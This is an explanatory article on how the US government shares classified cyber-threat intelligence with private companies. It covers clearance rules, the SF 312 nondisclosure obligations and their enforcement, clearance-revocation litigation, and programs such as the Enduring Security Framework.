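# Classified threat briefings and the secrecy they impose on company staff

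## Classified information and who may receive it

In a classified threat briefing, a government agency gives employees of a private company secret information about a threat to that company, most often a foreign state's attempt to break into its computer networks. Only employees with a security clearance or one-time permission may attend, and they may not repeat what they hear to colleagues who have neither. Governments hold these briefings because their intelligence agencies sometimes learn of an intrusion before the victim does.

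In a typical case, an intelligence agency has been watching a foreign hacking group for months. Perhaps it reads the group's messages, has access to a server the group uses for break-ins, or has an informant. The agency then sees the group copying files out of an American company's network, which the company's own security staff have not noticed. The agency knows who the intruders are and perhaps which machines they control, and the company badly needs to know both.

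But a warning can reveal how the agency learned of the threat. If the hackers heard that someone had tipped off the company about a particular server, they could work out which of their channels was compromised, abandon it, and look for the informant. The agency would then lose sight of the group's other victims too. To prevent this, it classifies what it knows under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classification across the US government. The subjects that officials may classify include intelligence sources and methods, information from foreign governments, which would cover a tip from an allied service, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that bear on national security.

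Under the order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so a company's own network logs do not become classified merely because an agency keeps a classified file on the same intruder. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, and if they have significant doubt about the need to classify something, they should leave it unclassified. They must also set a date for declassification, by default ten years away and in most cases no more than 25. Neither date is of much use to a company, because an intruder can steal a network's data in days. Whenever practicable, the classifying official should put the classified part in a separate addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible level. This provision favors warnings that a company can share freely.

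### Levels and compartments

The three levels of classification differ in the harm that a leak could reasonably do. Confidential is for information whose release could damage national security, Secret is for serious damage, and Top Secret is for "exceptionally grave damage". The official who chooses the level must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority may make the initial decision to classify information. Everyone else carries existing markings forward, so a company employee's summary of a Secret report is also Secret.

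Some classified information requires separate approval in addition to a clearance at its level. For example, a person with a Top Secret clearance needs this approval to enter a compartment of sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the online text of the regulation that tells US companies how to handle classified information, defines SCI as intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes, and that agencies hold inside formal access controls. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets those controls.

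Special access programs similarly restrict access to other classified information. Unless the president specifically authorizes someone else, only the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general, the secretaries of defense, state, homeland security and energy, and the principal deputies of these officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level would not protect it.

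A threat warning that draws on intercepted messages may well be placed in an SCI compartment. A company whose staff hold only Secret clearances will not see it in that form, even if it directly concerns them.

### The three conditions for access

Under Executive Order 13526, a person may see classified information if they meet three conditions. An agency head or delegate must have found them eligible. They must have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, normally the government's Standard Form 312. They must also have a need-to-know, meaning an official reason to see that particular information.

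Even with a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement, a person must also have a need-to-know before receiving classified information. Suppose two engineers at the same company meet the first two conditions, both with Secret clearances, and an agency gives one of them a classified briefing about an intrusion. She may not tell her colleague what she learned until an authorized holder of the information decides that he requires it.

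Under the NISPOM rule, recipients meet that requirement if they need the information for tasks essential to a classified contract or program. This definition suits a firm that builds radar for the Air Force, but it fits less well for a company that does no classified work and wants the information only to expel a foreign state that has broken into its systems. The government has had to create other ways to share classified information with such companies, but most of the vocabulary comes from the contractor system, which came first.

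### How a company becomes cleared

The United States clears companies through the National Industrial Security Program. According to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that put the manual into regulation, the program grew out of a review that President George H. W. Bush ordered in 1990. At the time, an estimated 21 agencies imposed their own security requirements on contractors, and two agencies might require different safes for the same document. In 1993, Executive Order 12829 replaced these separate requirements with a single program. The Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security now hold authority under it.

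Most companies deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does this work for the Pentagon and, as of December 2020, for 33 other agencies under signed agreements. At that time it oversaw about 12,500 cleared entities, but the number of companies was lower because divisions, subsidiaries and branch offices are counted separately.

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance, which is a finding that the company is eligible for classified information. A government contracting office or a contractor that already holds a clearance must sponsor the company and identify a legitimate government need for it to have access. In practice, this need comes from a contract, a bid for one, or a subcontract. Wanting to hear about threats to its own network is not among the usual grounds. A company that has a clearance may not use it in advertising, though it may advertise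 jobs that require one.

After sponsorship comes an examination of the company. It must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful conduct. It also files Standard Form 328, on which it declares its foreign interests, and the reviewing agency decides whether a foreign owner, lender or other party could steer the company in a way that exposes secrets or harms classified work. If so, the company stays ineligible until it has put remedies in place. The NISPOM rule scales these to the foreign holding:

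- Where the foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat, a board resolution that shuts the shareholder out of classified information may be enough.
- Where the shareholder has a right to a seat but does not control the company, the two sides may sign a security control agreement, and at least one outside director must be a cleared US citizen.
- Where the shareholder effectively controls the company, a special security agreement may let it keep a voice on the board while denying it a majority there and any unauthorized access to secrets.

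Three company officials must hold clearances at the level of the facility clearance: the senior management official, who has ultimate authority over the facility; the facility security officer, who runs the security program day to day; and the official in charge of guarding against insider threats. One employee may fill more than one of these posts. Other directors and senior officers must either obtain clearances or, if the government agrees, be formally excluded from the company's classified information by a board resolution.

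The NISPOM rule requires a cleared company's senior management official to make decisions "based on classified threat reporting" and on an understanding of the effects of losing classified information. A cleared company therefore always has at least one person with real authority who is eligible to hear a classified warning at the company's clearance level, while an uncleared company may have no such person.

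### How an employee becomes cleared

The facility clearance clears only those officials. To request a clearance for any other employee, the company must determine that access is essential to work on a classified contract, and it must keep its requests to the minimum the work requires. The NISPOM rule forbids using such requests to build up "a cache of cleared employees", so a company cannot request clearances for its whole security team in case an agency later wants to talk to them.

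In a memorandum to federal agencies, the Director of National Intelligence, acting as Security Executive Agent, allows certain contractor personnel with key management and oversight functions to apply for access even though their work on any one contract would not normally qualify them. This helps executives who supervise many classified projects at once, but it applies only to contractor personnel.

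The employee fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about personal history, and gives fingerprints. The facility security officer, or another designated employee, checks the form for completeness and may not share the answers within the company or use them for anything else. Government investigators then look into the employee's background. Confidential and Secret access require the same tier of investigation, while Top Secret and SCI access require a more demanding one. Some agencies also require a polygraph. Officials weigh the results against national guidelines and tell the company whether the employee is eligible.

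Applicants with nothing adverse in their records may receive temporary eligibility while the full investigation continues, normally for no more than a year. Temporary Top Secret eligibility does not include access to SCI; the authority that controls the compartment decides whether to grant it. Before seeing any classified information, the employee signs the nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness. Once cleared, employees must report foreign contacts and get approval before private trips abroad, and automated record checks may continue for as long as they hold the clearance.

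### Rooms and computers

A company needs separate government approval to store classified material at work, even if the company and its employees hold clearances. The government first checks that the company has suitable containers or vaults and can control who enters the area. A computer that processes classified information needs its own authorization, and the company must appoint a qualified, cleared manager to look after it. Rooms for SCI need further accreditation.

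A company that has cleared staff but no room or computer system approved for classified information has to send them to a site with both to receive a warning. They can bring back only what they remember, and they cannot type that into an ordinary laptop.

### Routes for companies without classified contracts

The contractor system has never been the only route to classified information. The NISPOM rule expressly leaves agencies free, under several executive orders and the Atomic Energy Act, to give classified information under their control to any individual they designate outside that system. This allows arrangements with banks, power companies and other firms that hold no classified contracts.

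The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) set up the main standing program for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private-sector bodies, and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of it. An agency sponsors each applicant and decides whether they are eligible. Homeland Security processes the application if the sponsor asks, usually at the sponsor's expense. Access is limited to the Secret level unless the sponsor determines, case by case, that the applicant has a demonstrated and foreseeable need for Top Secret, SCI or a special access program.

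The order defines "private sector" in terms of the nation's critical infrastructure and key resources. The term covers corporate owners and operators whom the secretary of Homeland Security has determined to be part of that infrastructure, employees whose work relates to protecting it, people in certain coordinating positions, and subject matter experts. It also covers others who cannot get a clearance through the contractor program but who, in the secretary's judgment, need one. This last category gives the government a good deal of discretion, which a company cannot compel it to use.

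Executive Order 13549 is better suited to briefing people than to letting companies hold classified information, because any private facility that stores or uses such information under the order must still pass inspection and accreditation under the industrial program's standards. The information also stays under federal control after the briefing, and state and local disclosure laws do not apply to it. In *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info*, the Federation of American Scientists called "information sharing" a paradoxical term in this setting because sharing with cleared people also implies not sharing with everyone else. The federation thought that some otherwise qualified people might decline access for that reason.

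The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) brought this kind of sharing into the industrial program. It amended Executive Order 12829 to let the secretary of Homeland Security decide which companies and employees are eligible for classified information under a designated critical infrastructure protection program. It also designated the department's cybersecurity center as such a program and let the center make voluntary agreements with information-sharing organizations, which companies form to exchange warnings about threats. The secretary decides whether those organizations and their members may have any clearances the agreements require.

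The resulting scheme is called the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program. The Information Security Oversight Office's *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018) describes its purpose as sharing classified cybersecurity information with employees of private companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. Homeland Security performs most of the duties that a contractor's own security officer would, so the company needs much less security apparatus of its own. However, under the NISPOM rule, eligibility for this program is not equivalent to a facility clearance. Other agencies need not honor it as one, and it does not authorize the company to store classified material.

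An agency can give someone without a clearance one-time access, which is permission to hear specified classified information, often on a single day. *SEAD 8 Temporary Eligibility*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets policy for one-time access and other forms of temporary eligibility. The directive rests on several executive orders, including 13526, 13549 and 12968. Executive Order 12968 (Federal Register, 1995) sets the general rule that nobody it covers receives access without a finding of eligibility and a need-to-know. A person granted one-time access takes on the same duty of secrecy as someone with a standing clearance.

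In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 also allows an agency head or a delegate to disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible, if lives are in immediate danger or the defense of the country requires it. The agency must disclose as little information as possible to as few people as possible, and promptly report the disclosure to the office where the information originated. The information stays classified afterward. An impending attack on a power grid would clearly qualify. The theft of a company's designs is a harder case, because it threatens no one's life and may have been going on for a year.

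### Why citizenship matters

All these routes favor US citizens. The NISPOM rule requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access, and non-citizens cannot receive temporary eligibility. The rule defines a "foreign interest" to include foreign governments, foreign companies, and any individual who is not a citizen or national of the United States. By this reasoning, telling a secret to a foreign employee is close to releasing it to the employee's country. Permanent residents count as foreign under this definition, however long they have lived in the United States.

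The rule has one exception, the limited access authorization. The government may grant it in rare cases where a non-citizen has unusual skills urgently needed for a specific government contract, and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official of the contracting agency must approve it. The authorization covers only specified Confidential or Secret information that the government has determined it may release to the person's home country.

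A limited access authorization never covers Top Secret information, information supplied by a third country, or any intelligence information. A warning about a foreign hacking group is nearly always intelligence information. An engineer with this authorization may therefore be allowed to work on a Secret radar component but not to attend an agency's briefing on who has been reading the company's email.

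## What a cleared employee signs and what it forbids

Company employees normally sign Standard Form 312 (SF 312) before a classified briefing begins, however they came to be included. The form, titled *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, is a 12-clause contract between the individual and the United States. The latest edition dates from July 2013. When it came out, the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* put the number of cleared people who had to sign it at nearly 5 million. The employer is not a party to the contract, so a chief executive cannot release a subordinate from it.

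### What the signer promises

Clause 1 applies to classified information whether or not it is marked. It includes "oral communications", so it covers briefings in which an agency hands over no documents. It also applies to information that meets the standards for classification while officials are still deciding whether to classify it. Contractors' employees can produce such information themselves. Under Executive Order 13526, an employee who writes something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

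The central promise is in clause 3. Signers agree never to divulge classified information unless they have officially verified that the government has authorized the recipient to receive it, or have prior written notice from the responsible agency that they may disclose it. A colleague's statement that he has a Top Secret clearance is not enough. The clause has no exception for managers, company lawyers, directors or regulators.

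Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorized official before repeating it. This can be hard to apply after a spoken briefing, because the analyst may have mixed secret reporting with news from that morning's paper. Until the official answers, the employee must treat all of it as secret.

Under clause 8, the agreement's obligations last for as long as the signer has access "and at all times thereafter", unless the government releases the signer in writing. Changing jobs or giving up the clearance does not end them. A leak does not free the signer to talk either, because under Executive Order 13526 an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify the same or similar information. An employee who heard about an intrusion in a briefing may be unable to confirm it to her colleagues even after the press reports it.

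Under clause 7, classified information remains the property of the government or under its control. Signers must return any classified material on demand, or when the job or relationship that gave them access ends, and keeping it may be a crime. When they leave, they sign a debriefing statement at the foot of the form, promising to tell the FBI if any unauthorized person tries to get classified information from them, which, read literally, would include an unauthorized boss who keeps asking for it.

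Under clause 5, signers assign to the government, in advance, all royalties and other payments that result from disclosing classified information in breach of the agreement. The clause is aimed mainly at authors, but its wording would also cover an employee who sold a secret warning to a hedge fund.

### Prosecution

Clause 4 lists several laws that a signer might break, because no single US statute makes every leak of classified information a crime. In title 18 of the US Code, section 641 covers the theft of government property and records, section 793 the mishandling of national defense information, section 794 passing such information to a foreign government, section 798 codes and communications intelligence, and section 1924 removing and keeping classified documents. The list also includes the Intelligence Identities Protection Act of 1982, which protects the names of covert agents. Two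 other provisions are marked with an asterisk because they do not apply to signers from outside government.

Section 798 probably applies most directly to threat briefings, because it covers classified information that the government obtained by intercepting communications, and warnings about foreign hackers may well come from such intercepts. It has no exception for good motives, but a prosecutor would have an unattractive case against an engineer who told a colleague a secret to stop a theft from their company.

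A trial can also expose more than the leak did. The former CIA director William Colby wrote, in a letter the Supreme Court later quoted, that the law could require the government to confirm the secret or add to it in open court, and that the likely damage could rule out a prosecution. Congress reduced the problem in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets judges replace some secret evidence with summaries.

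British law relies more on statute than on contract. The Official Secrets Act 1989 binds people whether or not they have signed anything, and "signing the Official Secrets Act" only reminds them of duties they already have. Members of the intelligence services, and anyone a minister has notified in writing, commit an offense if they disclose without authority any information about security or intelligence that they hold through that work, even if the disclosure does no harm. Other officials and government contractors commit an offense only if the disclosure is damaging. An employee of an ordinary company who receives a warning in confidence from an official also commits an offense by disclosing it, if the disclosure is damaging and the employee knew or had reasonable cause to believe that it would be. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, compared with ten under sections 793 and 798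 in the United States. In *R v Shayler* (2002) the House of Lords held that the act allows no public-interest defense.

### Civil suits

Under clause 6, the government may seek any available remedy, including a court order to stop a disclosure before it happens. The leading case on enforcing a secrecy agreement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA employee, wrote a book, *Decent Interval*, about the agency's activities in South Vietnam. When he joined the CIA in 1968, he signed an agreement not to disclose classified information and not to publish anything about the agency without its prior approval. He published the book without submitting the manuscript, and the government sued.

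The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified, but Snepp still lost. The Court held that he had breached a duty of trust by skipping the review, whatever the book contained, because a former agent relying on his own judgment might reveal something whose importance only the agency could see. It placed his profits in a constructive trust, which meant he had to hand them to the government. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

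The Court preferred this remedy because nominal damages would deter nobody, and to win punitive damages the CIA might have had to reveal to a jury some of the confidences it was trying to protect. Justice Stevens, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, argued in dissent that a book with no secrets in it had not harmed the interest in confidentiality that the agreement protected, and that no statute, contract term or common-law rule supported taking the profits.

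SF 312 is less restrictive than Snepp's agreement. It does not require signers to submit their writings for review, and it forbids only the disclosure of classified information, so a company employee who wrote a book with nothing classified in it would not break it. Clause 5 covers only money earned by disclosing classified information. People given access to sensitive compartmented information sign a separate agreement, Form 4414, which requires review of writings that touch on that material.

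It is less clear how far the rest of *Snepp* applies to company staff. The Court stressed that few government jobs involve as much trust as a CIA agent's, and an engineer who attended a single briefing is in a position of far less trust. But signers of SF 312 accept in clause 1 that the government is placing "special confidence and trust" in them, and government lawyers would surely rely on those words.

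The usual temptation in a company is to tell a colleague something useful without being paid for it, so a lawsuit over profits has little relevance in practice. An injunction would come too late if the employee had already told the colleague.

### Loss of clearance

The government can withdraw a clearance much more easily than it can sue or prosecute. It needs no jury and does not have to show that the employee leaked anything. An employee with only one-time access has no standing clearance to lose, but the agency can decline to invite them again.

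Courts have mostly stayed out of clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), reprinted by FindLaw. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a base in Bremerton, Washington, that refits Trident nuclear submarines, where every job was sensitive. The Navy denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. It then fired him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal.

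The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance and whether Egan could have moved to a job that did not need one, but not whether the denial was justified. "No one has a 'right' to a security clearance", Justice Blackmun wrote. Officials may grant one only when that is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", and the Court thought that a board weighing the evidence in the ordinary way would favor the employee in doubtful cases. A clearance decision is also a prediction about future behavior, and it may rest on something that is not the person's fault, such as having close relatives in a hostile country.

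Lawyers disagree about how much *Egan* settled. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that the case was originally about what Congress had intended in a statute, and that the Court strayed into discussing presidential power. Officials have since cited that discussion to claim broad and even unchecked authority. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a middle position, holding that *Egan* limits what judges may review but does not take away their jurisdiction. The court still ruled against the employee, who said his clearance had stalled in retaliation for a discrimination complaint.

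The Trump administration used the power against a company's staff in April 2025. In the White House memorandum *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, the president ordered agencies to revoke any clearance held by Christopher Krebs. Krebs had led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies defend their networks, and by then worked for the security company SentinelOne. The president accused Krebs of censorship while in government and objected to Krebs's correct statements that nobody had rigged the 2020 election. He also ordered agencies to suspend clearances at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", pending a review. The memorandum contains no allegation of a leak or any other misconduct by those employees.

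SentinelOne said in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025) that fewer than 10 of its employees had clearances, that all of them needed the clearances to secure government systems, and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later, telling colleagues, as The Record reported, that "this is my fight, not the company's". The effect would be worse for a company that depended on cleared staff to hear about threats to its own network. The president could cut off those warnings with a single order, for reasons unrelated to how the staff had handled secrets.

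### Court rulings on retaliation

For a long time, an order revoking a security clearance seemed impossible to challenge. Goldberg recalled in the *Yale Law Journal* that when President Trump announced in 2018 that he had revoked former CIA director John Brennan's clearance, commentators thought even this obvious retaliation fell within the executive's nearly unchecked authority.

Several federal judges in Washington have since disagreed. On December 23, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled for Mark Zaid, a lawyer whose clients include government whistleblowers. Judge Amir Ali called the cancellation of Zaid's clearance retribution for representing people who had complained about the government, and noted that officials had denied Zaid the process others receive. PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* quotes Ali's remark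 that the court was joining "several others in this district" in blocking summary revocations meant to penalize lawyers. Under the order, the government can still revoke Zaid's clearance for independent reasons.

The government appealed. It promised to obey the injunction in the meantime but did not rule out another attempt by intelligence agencies to revoke the clearance, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. The Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* reported the Justice Department's argument that, under *Egan*, courts cannot review the president's decision. The government also told the district court that the case raises substantially the same issues as its appeals over executive orders against law firms, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the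 President*. The Knight Institute, which filed a brief supporting Zaid, lists the appeal as argued on May 14, 2026, and awaiting a decision.

It is unclear how much a ruling for Zaid would help company staff. He lost his clearance because of his work for his own clients. The employees at SentinelOne faced suspension because of a colleague, Krebs, so they would need a different argument, perhaps that the government had punished them for their association with him. If the Justice Department wins, judges in Washington may not be able to consider that argument.

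### What the government can and cannot make secret

SF 312 covers only information that is classified or awaiting a classification decision, and Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. Suppose an agency tells an engineer in a Secret briefing that a foreign group has been entering her company's network from a particular internet address. She now has four pieces of information, and the rules treat them differently.

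A cleared employee may not repeat a briefer's classified statement to anyone who isn't authorized to hear it, even if the statement is about her own company's network. She may not paraphrase it either, because a paraphrase keeps the original's classification.

The company's own server logs remain unclassified, so secrecy law does not stop staff from reading, sharing or publishing them. Logs from a system that the company runs under a government contract may be treated differently, since they could count as information produced for the government. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something new and the compilation meets the order's other standards, including the one on ownership.

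The hardest case is a log entry that the engineer finds because of the briefing. The entry was there before the briefing, and it still belongs to the company. But if she picks that one line out of ten million and tells an uncleared colleague to look at it, he can guess which address the agency is watching, even though the line itself is not secret. The order has no rule for this situation. On a cautious reading, she needs the agency's permission before she points to the entry, and the best time to ask is before the briefing ends. A colleague who knew nothing of the briefing and found the same entry in a routine search could tell anyone about it.

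The fact that the briefing took place is secret only if an official has classified it, because SF 312 does not make every meeting with an agency secret. There can be good reason to classify it. If the hackers learned that an intelligence agency had called in one company's head of security, they might conclude that someone had discovered them. The order lets agencies refuse to confirm or deny that certain records exist, so the mere existence of something can be classified. A large annual briefing for a whole industry is much less likely to need this protection. If the briefer has not made clear whether the fact of the briefing is classified, clause 3 requires the engineer to ask.

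The order forbids officials to classify information to spare an agency or a private organization embarrassment, so they may not classify news of a breach to protect the company's reputation. They also may not classify information to hide inefficiency or administrative error, or to restrain competition. These bans restrict officials, and they do not permit the engineer to reveal a secret because she thinks it was improperly classified.

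### Lawful ways to object

A cleared employee can challenge the classification of information she receives. Under Executive Order 13526, authorized holders who believe in good faith that information is wrongly classified are "encouraged and expected" to say so, including those outside the agency that classified it. Agencies must offer review by an impartial official or panel and protect challengers from retribution. A challenger who loses can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose decisions on declassification bind the whole government unless the president overrules them.

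The panel is too slow to help with a live intrusion. It had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline for answering, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). New procedures issued that month let the panel return such cases to the agencies and settle similar appeals with one decision, which may shorten the queue.

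Clause 10 of SF 312, added in the 2013 edition, preserves employees' existing rights to communicate with Congress, to report wrongdoing to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), and to use any other whistleblower protection. It creates no new rights, so an employee whom no other law protects gains nothing from it.

Many of the laws listed in clause 11 protect federal employees or members of the armed forces, while contractor staff are protected less consistently. Some of the listed provisions on intelligence inspectors general let employees of the intelligence agencies' contractors take an urgent concern to Congress. A separate statute, section 4712 of title 41, protects federal contractors' employees from dismissal for reporting lawbreaking, gross waste or danger to the public connected with a federal contract, but it does not cover intelligence contractors' staff who report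 on the intelligence agencies' activities. An engineer at a company with no government contract, who attended a briefing only because her employer was a target, may not be protected by any of these laws.

The subject of the report also matters, because Clause 10 refers to violations of law, mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If an agency knew hackers could shut down a hospital's equipment and warned nobody, that might well qualify. A foreign state's theft of a company's designs would not normally qualify, because the wrongdoer is not the US government. None of these channels allows the engineer to tell her uncleared manager.

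It has also become riskier for contractors to share information with Congress. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) reported that an executive order of November 20, 2026 requires federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or an agency considers privileged, and a company that refuses may lose its contracts and be barred from new ones. *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) argued that contractors must now choose between risking the survival of their business and facing contempt proceedings in Congress later. The order is directed at companies that receive requests, so it may not cover an employee who approaches a committee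 on her own. If the committee then asks her employer to confirm what she said, the employer must notify the White House.

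## Classified briefings and the programs that deliver them

In the late 2000s the US government began inviting groups of chief executives to classified briefings on foreign hackers. It invited defense contractors first, because their networks held weapon designs that the hackers wanted, and technology companies later. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, also built standing programs for companies' technical staff. Most of the information those programs send out today is unclassified.

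### The Pentagon's warning to its contractors

Late in 2006, hackers began a series of intrusions that took several terabytes of data on the F-35 fighter, according to The World's *A huge intelligence screw-up turned the government and private companies into cyberwarfare* (2014), an excerpt from Shane Harris's book *@War*. Investigators traced the hackers to China. The hackers had broken in through the companies building the jet, whose networks were generally less well defended than the military's.

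The Air Force sent an investigator to Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor, where the company's lawyers met him. He asked for a laptop to see what software employees used and look for ways hackers could get in. The lawyers gave him a new one that had never been connected to Lockheed's network. Investigators got a proper look only after angry generals demanded cooperation, and they found that hackers had entered the network repeatedly. Harris suggests that the company feared for its contracts and its share price. US officials did not disclose the extent of the theft either, perhaps to avoid embarrassment or to keep the Chinese from learning that someone was watching them.

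The Pentagon called the chief executives of the biggest defense firms to a secure room, gave them temporary clearances, and told them about successful attacks on the government and their own companies. Nextgov's *Defense contractors receive classified information on hacker threats* (2009) quotes James Lewis, a cybersecurity specialist at a Washington think tank, who said the executives "went in with dark hair and came out with white hair".

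The date of this meeting is uncertain. Nextgov put it in mid-2008, while Harris (2014), in *Google's secret NSA alliance*, another excerpt from the same book, put it in the summer of 2007. Both mention the white hair, so they are almost certainly describing the same meeting. The Nextgov report appeared within a year of the later date and drew on interviews with a dozen government and industry officials, which is a reason to prefer its date. The earlier date is also plausible, since it would fall between a severe attack on Pentagon computers in June 2007 and the department's launch of its program for contractors that September.

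### The Enduring Security Framework

The Pentagon soon extended the idea to technology companies. In October 2008 the government told the NSA to work with the Department of Homeland Security on a cross-industry group, according to a 2024 booklet from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The booklet attributes the decision to growing concern about foreign investment in American companies and to a series of informal roundtables that the deputy defense secretary, Gordon England, had held with industry. The group became the Enduring Security Framework, and its executives first met in January 2009.

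In emails that the NSA later released, Google's Eric Schmidt and the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, discussed an invitation to one of the framework's meetings (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012). Alexander wrote that the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security had started the framework with 18 American chief executives to deal with security problems that were generally classified and that nobody could solve alone.

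The executives came to Washington two or three times a year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence hosted the sessions with the Defense and Homeland Security departments, and Alexander took part. KUNC's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs*, a public radio report from 2012, says each executive received a Top Secret clearance for one day, a form of the one-time access described earlier. Officials told them about foreign threats and also about some of the cyberweapons the United States had built, reasoning that others would learn to do whatever American hackers could do.

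Before the briefing, the executives signed an agreement not to disclose what they heard. A telecommunications executive who attended several sessions told Harris that officials warned them, "in so many words", that anyone who broke the agreement would spend the rest of their life in prison. The warning exaggerated the penalty for telling a colleague or a reporter, though passing defense secrets to a foreign government can bring a life sentence. The telecommunications executive once told Alexander that the information Alexander was sharing could endanger the country if it leaked. Alexander replied that he knew, and that it was a risk the government took.

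The framework's best-known warning came in the spring of 2010, when officials told the heads of companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard, "We can turn your computer into a brick." An attacker could make a computer useless by replacing its firmware, the low-level software that tells the hardware how to work, with a bad version. The manufacturers already knew about the design flaw that made this possible, but they had not realized that an adversary could get in and use it to destroy computers. They changed the design after the briefing.

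Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft did most of the industry's share of the work, which Alexander said took 18 months. The case suited this kind of briefing because the engineers knew about the flaw, so an executive could tell them that fixing it was now a priority without repeating anything secret. A warning that a particular foreign group is inside the company's network is much harder to pass on this way.

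According to Alexander's emails, technical staff from the agencies and companies would first agree on a set of security principles. The NSA would then arrange a classified briefing to describe the threats those principles would reduce and ask chief executives to commit their companies to the work. In June 2012, after staff from Google, Apple and Microsoft had agreed on principles, Alexander invited Schmidt to a four-hour session on mobile devices at a secure site near the San Jose airport. Schmidt replied that he would be on the east coast.

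The secret briefing was partly a sales pitch. Officials chose the evidence, and an executive could not ask uncleared engineers whether it justified the cost. This was less of a problem at a company like Google, whose specialists, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, had worked on the framework's projects during the previous year and could at least judge whether the proposed fix made technical sense.

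Google also received a briefing about an attack on itself. In December 2009 its engineers discovered an intrusion, traced it to a server in Taiwan, and concluded that China was behind it. According to Harris, the government then gave Google co-founder Sergey Brin a temporary clearance to attend a classified briefing on the campaign. Government analysts had attributed the campaign to a unit of the Chinese army, a more specific finding than Google could make on its own. Harris also reports, citing unnamed officials, that Google agreed to give the NSA information about traffic on its networks in return for intelligence about foreign hackers.

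The framework now has three levels. Chief executives set its direction together with the Director of National Intelligence and the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security. Senior officials and companies' chief technology officers oversee panels of specialists, who write the technical recommendations. By CISA's count, industry membership has almost tripled since the framework began. Communications companies joined in 2021, and the first public document bearing the framework's name, on threats to 5G mobile networks, came out the same year.

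In fiscal 2024 the framework still operated under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, with the NSA as its secretariat, according to the NSA's annual review (2024). Homeland Security disbanded that council in March 2025. The council had exempted groups like the framework from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings and public records.

### The Defense Department's program for contractors

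Three briefings a year don't give an executive enough information to run a company's defenses. The Pentagon's program for contractors was meant to supply information more steadily. It started in September 2007, but officials needed another year to work out a legal arrangement for sharing information in confidence. According to ExecutiveGov, the program had 16 member companies in 2008. By the spring of 2009 it had 30.

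At that time the Pentagon briefed the members every two weeks and gave them two reports. One was unclassified, so executives could give it to the technicians who ran their networks. The other was classified and contained what Robert Lentz, the official in charge, called "contextual information". Nextgov found that many members did not want to confirm their membership. An industry official said some executives feared that hackers would try harder if they knew the military considered a company's data worth protecting.

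The program still works on both levels. Its current rules are in part 236 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities*. Any defense contractor may join if it owns or operates an unclassified computer system that handles "covered defense information", which is unclassified but sensitive material such as engineering drawings for a weapon. The company signs a standard contract with the government called a Framework Agreement, which, unlike SF 312, binds the company.

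Contractors must report an intrusion to the government within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects covered defense information, whether or not they have joined the program. They must keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the department wants them, and send in any malicious software they isolate. Members may also choose to report suspicious activity that falls outside these requirements.

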